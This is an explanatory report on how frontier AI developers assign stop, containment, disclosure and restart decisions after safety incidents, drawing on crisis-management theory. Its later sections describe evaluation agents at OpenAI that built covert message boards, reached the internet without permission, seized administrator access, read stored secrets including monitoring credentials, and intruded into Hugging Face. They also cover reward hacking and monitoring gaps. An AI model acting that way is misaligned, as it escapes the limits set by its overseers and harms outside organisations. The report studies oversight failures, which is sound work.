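# How AI developers reorganise decision-making and information flow after a serious safety incident

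## What has to be decided after a serious incident, and who normally decides it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A serious safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the developer's handling of it, causes or nearly causes significant harm. After such an incident, the developer has to decide who may halt work, who may let it resume and who is told about the incident. The rules that assign these decisions to particular people are called decision rights. Before 2026, most large developers had put some of their decision rights in writing, mainly in voluntary safety policies written with new model releases in mind.

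### Where an incident can occur

Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL) runs, which reward the model for completing tasks. During an RL run, the model may already be writing code and operating other software, so it can do damage well before any customer has access to it.

Developers also run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. These tests have hazards of their own, because the testers want to see the model at its most capable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, evaluators use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, so that they can estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A test of hacking ability, for example, puts a very capable system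 to work with some of its usual restraints removed.

Internal use comes next. Staff work with new models every day, sometimes before release and sometimes on sensitive jobs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a category for "high-risk internal deployments", such as building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Release to customers comes last, when the main worry becomes misuse, for example by someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

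The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both arose from evaluations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry on each in its public monitor of AI incidents: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*.

| Developer | Date | What happened | Reported response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
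| OpenAI | July 2026 | Models under internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Stronger safeguards at both companies | OECD |
| Anthropic | April to July 2026 | Models under test gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations | Temporary halt in training, tighter security, organisational changes | OECD |

Both entries are AI-generated summaries, so they are useful for little more than orientation. The press coverage relies heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson promised in late July a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date for it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions during the investigation. Developers also rarely publish organisation charts,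 so an outsider can learn that Anthropic made "organizational changes" but not who reports to whom afterwards.

The published safety frameworks are better evidence in one respect, because companies wrote most of them before the incidents became public and so were not defending what happened later. However, the frameworks only record who should decide and do not show who actually did.

### Stop, contain, tell, restart

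After a serious incident, a developer has to decide whether to stop the work, how to contain the damage, whom to tell, and when to restart. These decisions require different knowledge, and different people can make them, although together they are commonly called "incident response".

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. People usually have to use it when they know least about the incident. Deciding how much to stop is as hard as deciding whether to stop. A company can halt the single run that went wrong, every run of the same kind, or all work on its strongest models. A narrow stop disrupts little, but it only makes sense if somebody already understands the cause. A wide stop doesn't require that understanding, but it idles expensive computers and many people whose work had nothing to do with the problem.

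Containment means dealing with the damage that remains after a model's run is stopped, such as a password it has obtained or a server it has damaged at another company. Security engineers do most of this work, and they must also preserve the records that investigators will want. These two aims can conflict, because the quickest way to clean a compromised machine is often to wipe it, which destroys the evidence.

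After a serious incident, a developer has to decide what to tell its safety staff, executives, directors and other employees, who may each hear a different amount at a different time. It also has to decide what to tell the organisations that were harmed, the authorities and the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers part of this. The company published it on May 28 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI checks whether the law requires it to report each incident and considers whether any other outreach is advisable. A developer does not fully control the timing of disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went public about the intrusion on July 16 and that OpenAI gave its own account on July 21.

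Restarting requires more evidence than stopping. A suspicion can justify a halt, but permission to resume should mean that somebody has found the cause and has reason to think the fix works. There is also more pressure, because by then the losses from each further day of delay are visible. The developer has to decide who can approve a restart and on what conditions. One possible condition is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Google DeepMind already asks for safety cases when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which the company sees a heightened risk of severe harm. It uses them to judge whether its safeguards for a deployment are adequate, which is related to deciding whether to restart after an incident but is a different question.

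In practice, the four decisions overlap. Engineers may still be containing the damage while lawyers work out whom to notify, and a company could resume low-risk work long before it has finished explaining itself in public.

### Emergency response and lasting reorganisation

All four belong to the emergency response, which lasts hours to weeks. Lasting reorganisation takes months and changes reporting lines, committees, budgets or written policy. This difference matters when judging what a company has learned. Pausing a run until engineers have patched the fault leaves the organisation as it was, but requiring a safety lead to sign off every later run of that kind changes how it makes decisions.

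OpenAI's written procedure has the same division. The *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, an alarm may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant teams. Response teams investigate the root cause and contain the harm. The company turns to longer-term fixes only after the investigation. It "may" also hold a retrospective "if needed" to write down the lessons, which makes the step most likely to carry knowledge from one incident to the next optional.

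The plan deliberately defines an incident broadly, which seems sensible because events that fall well short of severe harm can still lead to an investigation. In the same document, OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An intrusion that led to an investigation with board oversight appears to have been much less serious than that, since nobody stole customer data, according to the OECD's summary.

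It is hard to trace a lasting change back to an incident. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) aims to have central records of all the company's critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The same plan was already in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, about a week before Hugging Face's disclosure, so someone who read only the roadmap that autumn could mistake the plan for a response to the summer's events. The goal of producing a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded inside AI companies, added to the roadmap on October 19, is more likely to be a response, though the roadmap does not link it to those events.

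Unlike containment, lasting changes can be put off for months, and they also compete with everything else the company wants to do. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted to use the same resources for more basic improvements. That may well have been the right decision.

### Who held these decisions before July 2026

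OpenAI's governing document was version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which the company still described in May 2026 as its foundation. The framework has advisory, management and board layers.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders, reviews the test results for each model that the framework covers, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can act without the SAG, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The closest thing the framework has to an emergency procedure is a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly,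 in which the SAG handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership on any immediate reaction.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is above management. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were then the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed its safety concerns. It can also review management's decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision. The committee has no part in the fast track. It depends on management to brief it, so the speed of internal reporting matters. By 2026 it was a committee of the board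 of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited separately oversees the same kinds of risk for European purposes.

**Anthropic** revised its policy often in 2026, with version 3.3 taking effect on May 26 and version 3.4 on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the main decisions jointly. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, colleagues criticise it, and the two officers decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it implies for development and deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions and receives reports that somebody has broken the policy.

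The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of a Risk Report decision after the two officers have made it. The only exception is when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this rule as already in place in February 2026. On April 29, version 3.2 also allowed the Trust to ask for external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

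The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Directors therefore have more control over lasting reorganisation, at least where it affects the policy, than over the emergency response. Version 3.1 made explicit in April that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it deems this appropriate. The governance section does not specify who would order a pause, but presumably the same two officers would.

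**Google DeepMind.** Version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 17, 2026, was the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Its one-paragraph governance section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" (ways to pass a warning to someone with more authority or expertise). It describes responsibilities as clearly defined across the organisation but names no office or committee. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google may well have precise private rules, but readers cannot tell from the published text who would halt an evaluation outside working hours.

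METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, commits to stop developing a model if the model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The comparison dates from December 2025, so it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both of which have since been revised.

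Most conditions of this sort require work to stop if a model becomes capable of something dangerous before the safeguards are ready. They are poorly suited to an evaluation that spills over into somebody else's systems, because the model may have crossed no new threshold and the fault may lie in the test environment or in how people ran it. The chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic could still order a halt under their general authority. The written rules were least detailed on restarting work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both set out who weighs the evidence before a model goes forward, but none of the three companies' published governance provisions contained a separate procedure for resuming halted work.

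## Why does a crisis push decisions upward, and when is that a mistake?

When an event falls outside the written rules, people usually refer it to someone more senior. At OpenAI or Anthropic, that person is likely to be the chief executive. Organisational researchers have argued since the 1960s that almost every kind of crisis pushes decisions upward, a claim they call the centralisation thesis. Centralisation means moving decisions to fewer people, either higher up or in one central unit, while delegation means giving them to people closer to the work. Whether moving a decision upward helps depends largely on who understands the problem and whether that person wants the same outcome as the leaders.

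### From threat to tighter control

The political scientist Charles Hermann gave the thesis its classic form in a 1963 paper, which Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management* alongside work by some of its critics. In Hermann's definition, a crisis threatens something the organisation values highly, leaves little time to respond, and comes as a surprise.

Hermann expected authority to contract in a crisis. Decisions might move to a higher level, fewer people might take part in them, or the same few people might have to make many more of them. He also expected the organisation to gather and pass on information through fewer channels. The people still deciding then come under more strain, which leads them to consult even fewer people. Units that hear little from the top start to withdraw from it, so leaders lose the feedback they would need to see that their first response was wrong.

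Using fewer channels does not necessarily reduce the number of messages, and Hermann thought the remaining channels could well be overloaded. An executive might receive many reports but none from the engineer who understands the fault.

Hermann offered this as a model for others to test and called his evidence illustrative. Some came from interviews at the US State Department, where officials consulted fewer people as time pressure grew and needed approval from more senior staff for more dangerous problems. He also cited the French general staff, which in August 1914 kept to its planned offensive and neglected field commanders who were trying to warn of a German envelopment. He considered only responses that damage an organisation and set aside crises that bring people together. His examples therefore show that the harmful pattern occurs, but not how often.

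Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, extended the idea to individuals and groups as well as organisations. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity*, restate that paper's definition of a threat as an event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. Threat rigidity is the combined response to such a threat. People pay attention to less and draw on fewer sources of information. Control then passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy, and the organisation falls back on the response it has learned best. Class notes on the paper, *threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), also list more formal procedures and cost-cutting among the effects on organisations.

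Staw and colleagues based the argument on a review of earlier research, including laboratory experiments on individuals under stress. The step from a stressed person to a stressed company is only an analogy, though a plausible one. More than four decades later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, called for research on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

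Rigidity is sometimes useful. If an attacker has stolen a password, a company wants its security staff to revoke it immediately and by routine, without discussion. But rigidity can do harm when the event is new. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that a good response to a large or unfamiliar emergency may need more flexibility than tight control allows. An AI agent that behaves in a way its developers did not expect is closer to an unfamiliar emergency, even if parts of the clean-up are routine.

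### Crises that did not centralise

In 1993 Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin directly challenged the thesis that crises push decisions upward. They pointed out that much of the early evidence came from international crises, in which researchers had concentrated on presidents, monarchs and their closest advisers. Such studies will naturally find important decisions being made at the top. The three authors also looked at riots, disasters and hostage-takings, and separated strategic decisions, which set the overall direction of a response, from operational ones about how to carry it out. They found several patterns that the thesis does not predict.

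Sometimes control moved downward informally. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers still wanted to attempt the Moon landing, but the astronauts had felt the jolt and were more aware of the damage. Ground control gradually gave the crew a larger part in bringing the spacecraft home. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, the masters of nearby ships began the rescue on their own initiative, and the master of the largest ship coordinated it. Officials hastily set up a policy centre on land but had little left to do except follow the news, deal with the press and manage a crowd of volunteers.

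Other organisations had delegated decisions in advance in case their leaders could not be reached. According to the same paper, American presidents from Eisenhower onward had authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a strike disabled Washington.

The paper's clearest example of central control failing is the 1985 disaster at the Heizel football stadium in Brussels, in which 39 people died. For about 25 minutes, police officers in the stands watched the violence between rival supporters grow. They had no specific orders for this situation and no authority to act. They could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone above him, so the people who did have authority to act did not know what was happening.

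Local improvisation can also fail. 't Hart and colleagues mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Bhopal chemical disaster, where operators improvised as the problems escalated but failed to contain them.

They derived eight hypotheses from these cases and left them for others to test. Under severe time pressure, they expected leaders of a rigid hierarchy to centralise further while the people below them became paralysed. In a more flexible organisation, they expected leaders to give up control or disclaim responsibility, and people near the event to act on their own. They also expected rivalry between departments to be weakest when there are only minutes or hours to decide, and to return as the urgency fades. If so, departments will compete more over a lasting reorganisation than over the emergency response, and the company may look unusually united for a few days after an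 incident.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested whether stress makes leaders of small groups less willing to listen. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and told each one that he would work with a partner, whom he saw on a screen. The partner was a recording. Half the students saw a lieutenant, who outranked them, and the rest saw a seaman, whom they outranked.

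Each student looked at 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns and judged which pattern in each pair had more white. The patterns were so similar that there was no real basis for a correct answer. After making a first choice, the student saw the partner's choice, which usually differed from his own, and then made a final decision. To create stress, the researchers told some students that only their own final score would count for the team and that tear gas would enter the room during the task, though no gas was used.

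| Student's rank relative to partner | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| Higher | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Lower-ranking students gave way more often, as one would expect. Stress made both groups give way more often, by similar amounts, with no significant evidence that its effect depended on rank (p = 0.79). If the centralisation thesis were right, stress should have made the higher-ranking students more stubborn. Driskell and Salas concluded that people under stress become more receptive to information from others, whatever their position.

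The result is useful, but it only concerns listening. It doesn't test the right to decide, because every student made the final choice in every round, and his partner's opinion always reached him. In a company, an executive who takes over a decision may listen carefully to everyone in the room and still miss the crucial fact because the person who knows it isn't there. Deference from subordinates can also be dangerous. The same article cites a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

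### Perrow's dilemma and the reply to it

Listening more carefully does not help if there is no time to consult anyone. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this problem central to *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 book on hazardous technology. He classified systems by how tightly coupled and how complex they are. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand.

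Tightly coupled systems need central control because people must carry out a prescribed response quickly and in coordination, but when a system is complex, the operators nearest a fault need the discretion to investigate it.

| | Interactions mostly predictable | Interactions complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Centralise (dams) | Needs both, and they conflict (nuclear plants) |
| **Loose coupling** | Either can work (most manufacturing) | Delegate (universities, research firms) |

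Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both demands, so some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them. He argued for abandoning a few of these technologies.

AI development does not fit neatly into one category. A training run in which many AI agents use tools and exchange messages is complex, and software can do damage in seconds. But a developer can usually stop a run without creating a new physical danger, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. Coupling is therefore looser for stopping a run than for containment, where an agent may already have changed something on another company's servers. Perrow's dilemma seems most serious for containment.

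Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed his pessimism. They studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers in a 1987 article. Even the lowest-ranking person on the deck who saw a danger had the authority and the duty to suspend flying without asking a superior. The navy did not punish people for false alarms.

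La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the argument in 1991 with observations from aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that authority in these organisations changes with workload. People follow rank and thick procedure manuals on quiet days, but when traffic builds up, decisions shift to whoever has the relevant skill. On a carrier, experienced non-commissioned officers then advise commanders and direct lieutenants.

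Senior people can help with a problem without taking the decision away from the person who has been following it. In air traffic control, one controller may be handling up to 25 aircraft at a busy time, and a senior colleague or the supervisor will come over to watch the screen too. They offer help and warnings, usually phrased as questions, and leave the controller in charge.

In a true emergency, people switch to another pattern, which they have rehearsed. If the computers fail, air traffic controllers already know to have aircraft circle to gain time. This is probably the best answer to Perrow, because the organisation decides the response centrally and in advance, when there is time to think, and the people on the spot carry it out without waiting for permission.

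Even so, hierarchy remains. One carrier captain told the researchers how important it was that deck crew report their mistakes, just after he had sentenced a catapult operator to three days in the ship's jail for leaving without permission to help his mother move house.

A 2001 study by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined the Incident Command System at a large fire department. The first officer to arrive at a fire takes command, even if junior, and hands over only after briefing a more senior officer. The commander adds roles such as planning and logistics when the fire requires them and removes them afterwards. Bigley and Roberts found that, within this structure, authority could pass to someone with specialist knowledge regardless of rank, and crews could improvise within limits they all understood. Centralisation and delegation can therefore coexist, since one commander can keep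 track of the whole operation while others make decisions about parts of it.

*Reexamining threat rigidity* recommends countering rigid responses with high-reliability principles and crew resource management, which trains aircrews to share information and question a captain's judgement. This advice seems reasonable, but it may not fully transfer to AI developers. The people La Porte and Consolini observed in high-reliability organisations knew almost everything technical about their equipment, whereas AI developers know much less about why a model behaves as it does. An aircraft carrier's crew also gets constant practice, with more than 10,000 landings in a six-month deployment, and the organisations in the study had until recently enjoyed relatively abundant resources.

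The Berkeley researchers had picked organisations with excellent safety records, so it is hard to tell which habits made those organisations safe. La Porte and Consolini presented their findings as a puzzle for existing theory, not a refutation. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* and concluded that Perrow's view fitted them better.

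### Formal and real authority

Decisions can move upward without any change in the rules. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how in a 1997 paper that distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over decisions). Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as the head of a research team. Each can work to find out which of several projects is best. Choosing without this information is dangerous because some projects are terrible.

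Suppose an executive has the formal right to choose between projects. If she has studied the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she does better to accept the team leader's recommendation, provided that their interests are close enough. The team leader then has real authority without the formal right to decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, but it could have real authority in the same way, since a leader with no time to study the test results will probably follow its advice.

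After an incident, leaders start reading the reports, asking for daily briefings, and questioning recommendations they would once have signed. Real authority moves upward even if nobody edits the framework, so an outsider who compares the policies from before and after the incident may miss the shift.

When an executive may overrule a team leader, he has less reason to research the decision well. If she has a 60% chance of informing herself, his research affects the decision at most 40% of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate formal authority strengthens his incentive to investigate, but his superior sometimes gets a project she would not have chosen. They also found that urgency and an overloaded superior both increase subordinates' real authority, since the superior has less opportunity to inform herself. An incident can therefore move real authority up or down,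 because it makes leaders more interested in one decision and leaves them less time for all the others.

### When should a biased team still decide?

The executive in that model can find things out for herself, but a 2002 paper by Wouter Dessein considers a leader who depends entirely on a better-informed subordinate. She can let him decide, knowing that his aims differ somewhat from hers, or she can ask him for a report and decide herself. If she asks for a report, he can slant it.

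To illustrate the trade-off, suppose leaders have to decide how much of a research programme to run after an incident. On their scale, 0 means stopping everything and 1 means running the programme as planned, though it is possible to run more than planned. The right level is the one the leaders would choose if they had the facts that only the team knows. Without those facts, they consider every level from 0 to 1 equally likely to be right. The team always wants to run slightly more than the right level, and this difference is its bias. The loss from a decision is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the right level, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

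With a bias of 0.1, a team that decides for itself always goes 0.1 too far. The loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If the leaders decide instead, they cannot take an exact number from the team at face value, because the team would add 0.1 to it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such a report can convey, assuming that it takes no effort to make and nobody can check it. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative credible report has two values. "Low" means that the right level is below 0.3, and "high" means that it is above. The leaders then choose the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the team would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The leaders' expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the loss from letting the team decide.

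With a bias of 0.3, the team would be tempted to answer "high" so often that its reports would not be credible. The leaders therefore ignore the reports and choose 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the team made the decision, the loss would be 0.09.

| Team's bias | Best credible report | Loss if the team decides | Loss if leaders decide | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
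| 0.1 | "Low" or "high" | 0.010 | 0.031 | Delegate |
| 0.3 | None | 0.090 | 0.083 | Centralise |

More generally, the loss under delegation is b², where b is the bias. The loss under central decision is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of distinct values a credible report can have. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Reports become useless once the bias reaches 0.25, and centralising becomes the better choice above about 0.289. In this example, leaders therefore do better to delegate whenever the team's aims are close enough to theirs for its reports to contain any information.

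Leaders who discover that a team is more biased than they thought have a good reason to centralise. When the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss from delegating grows ninefold, while the loss from deciding centrally less than triples. The loss from deciding centrally cannot exceed 0.083, because leaders can always disregard the team and choose the middle, but the loss from delegating to a biased team has no such limit.

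Suppose instead that the engineers were trying to be careful, and the incident showed that nobody had understood the range of things that could go wrong. If the possible levels now stretch from 0 to 2 and the bias is still 0.3, the loss from delegating is still 0.09, while the loss from deciding centrally on the best credible report is about 0.173. The leaders should now delegate, even to a team with the larger bias. Before taking a decision away from a team, they would need to know whether the incident exposed bad incentives or ignorance, which may not be clear for weeks.

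Dessein also studied a common compromise in which the team proposes and the leaders can veto. He found that keeping a veto usually leaves the leader worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is not an argument against emergency stops, because the model does not include catastrophes. It treats running too little and running too much as equally bad, while a developer worried about severe harm would give much more weight to running too much.

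The model also measures every loss by what the leaders want. If the chief executive is under pressure to ship a product and the safety team is cautious, centralising decisions may suit the chief executive but serve the public badly. Leaders can also depend less on the team's reports by using an independent audit or automated logs of what the agents did. The team cannot slant this information, so it would improve central decisions without changing anyone's incentives.

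The example also leaves out delay and overload. Harm can continue while a report travels upward and an answer comes back. The example has only one team and one decision, but a company that has just had a serious incident may want to review dozens of projects. If the same few executives take over all of them, each report gets less attention, and leaders who would have decided well on one project may choose the equivalent of 0.5 for most of the rest.

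## Why did early warnings not stop the work at OpenAI?

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led on-call staff to discover similar activity. Both times, the work continued because people close to it judged that it could, and what they had seen did not reach the people who needed that information in July. OpenAI's published accounts mention no executive taking part in these decisions, so as far as outsiders can tell, leaders did not overrule worried engineers.

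### Who knew what before July 20

OpenAI published the main evidence on August 26, 2026, in a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The agents were copies of AI models that used software tools to work through tasks. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately, and many to work without internet access. However, they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research systems. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board.

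| Date (2026) | Who | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | Work continued |
| June 27 | On-call staff | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using the board and moving through the internal network | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Leaders of a security incident | Artifactory had suffered an administrator-level compromise | Engineers repaired and rebuilt it |
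| July 7 | Unnamed approvers | Engineers had blocked the known flaw | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | Incident responders | Someone was using internal credentials in unusual ways | Responders traced this to the evaluation and began stopping runs |
| July 20 | Incident responders | Credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

OpenAI gives the least detail about late May. Neither account identifies the team or explains whether it reported what it saw and why the work continued. The agents had built the first board with login details that OpenAI gave them for ordinary use, so the team may have seen this as an odd use of a permitted tool. That would not explain the internet access as well, because OpenAI had tried to block it.

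The June 27 alert concerned a port sweep, in which software tries many possible entry points on a network to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, so some probing was normal. They also found the message board and saw that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised against stopping the work.

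The word "advised" doesn't establish who had the formal right to stop the run. Whoever held that right, the on-call staff had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because the run continued on their advice. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Responders seem to have discovered this only on July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked the service offline.

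### What the restart on July 7 missed

OpenAI responded quickly to the outage. It took the damaged Artifactory offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the software's maker about the flaw a day later. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the company paused a number of evaluations during the repairs and approved a restart on July 7. They do not say who approved the restart.

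According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board and did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. The rebuild erased the board, but only as a side effect.

That missing information probably mattered more for the restart than for the repair. Blocking a flaw in a package store does not change what a model has learned. The internal research model behind most of the later intrusion was trained while the board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings when the proper tools did not work. Anyone who knew this history would have had reason to expect the agents to try again, but someone who knew only about the software flaw could reasonably think the problem was solved. On July 8, agents reached the internet by another route and built a new board in a different part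 of Artifactory.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions no internal alert about it at the time. Many agents stopped at the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but OpenAI reports no decision to halt them. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

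Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on July 19. OpenAI might otherwise have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in their evidence. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin halting runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the company's servers.

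### Would better monitoring have been enough?

In both of its accounts, OpenAI stresses that these evaluations lacked chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

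This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Earlier detection would surely have helped, but its absence does not explain why people who already had a warning let the work continue. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted people, who investigated correctly up to the point of deciding what the alert meant. The response to another alert in July would also have depended on somebody's judgement, unless the rules required a halt.

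### Were the signals split between teams?

*Man-Made Disasters* (1978), by the British sociologist Barry Turner, offers one explanation for such failures. Turner studied official accident inquiries and concluded that disasters usually have a long incubation period, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate but nobody notices them or puts them together. Often the information is scattered among people who do not know that others hold the rest. Turner also described decoys, well-defined problems that draw attention away from a vaguer and more serious one.

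The July restart fits this well, because the leaders of the July 5 incident did not know about agent communication, although the late-May team and the June responders did. The compromised package store also looks like a decoy. Its cause and fix were clear, so an engineer could work on it diligently without asking how so many agents had learned the same trick.

The warnings staff saw were only part of the available evidence. Agents had written an unauthorised file to Artifactory as early as April 20. In late May, agents used login details found on the public internet to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but it would have shown that agents would use other people's accounts at that company.

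Turner's theory explains the events of June 27 less well. The on-call staff had information about the message board, the movement through the network and the source of the activity. They lacked some facts, notably about the administrator access, but they had enough to know that agents were communicating outside the channels OpenAI had provided.

### Had the warnings come to seem normal?

People can also have the relevant information but stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers see something perform differently than expected, examine it, and find a reason to accept it. They then judge the next deviation against the one they accepted. Nobody has to break a rule or act recklessly, and each decision can look sensible on its own.

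OpenAI's staff had some reason to get used to strange behaviour. The company describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its trainers didn't intend, as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to reduce. Most of the cheating it sees is fairly mundane, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and developers sometimes want a model to find an unexpected shortcut. Someone who sees agents cheat every week may regard a message board as another trick to patch when there is time.

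Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. It is unclear from the review whether this was common knowledge among researchers before the intrusion or whether they learned about it during the investigation, since the interviews took place in late July and August.

"Normalisation" may be too strong a word here. In Vaughan's sense, it requires a series of decisions that build on each other. The public record shows two occasions about a month apart, possibly involving different people, and there is no evidence in it that the June staff knew about the May sighting. These could have been two separate bad judgements. Staff also acted at once when they found the administrator-level compromise, so they had not come to accept everything that agents did.

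### Did the event fall between safety and security?

OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". The company adds that recognising such behaviour can take specialists from several teams, including security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

OpenAI does not explain how this worked on June 27. A security responder wants to know whether an intruder has got into the network, so learning that the suspicious traffic came from OpenAI's own test could have seemed like a good reason to close the matter. An alignment researcher would more likely have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated had started cooperating, but OpenAI's accounts do not mention one joining the June investigation.

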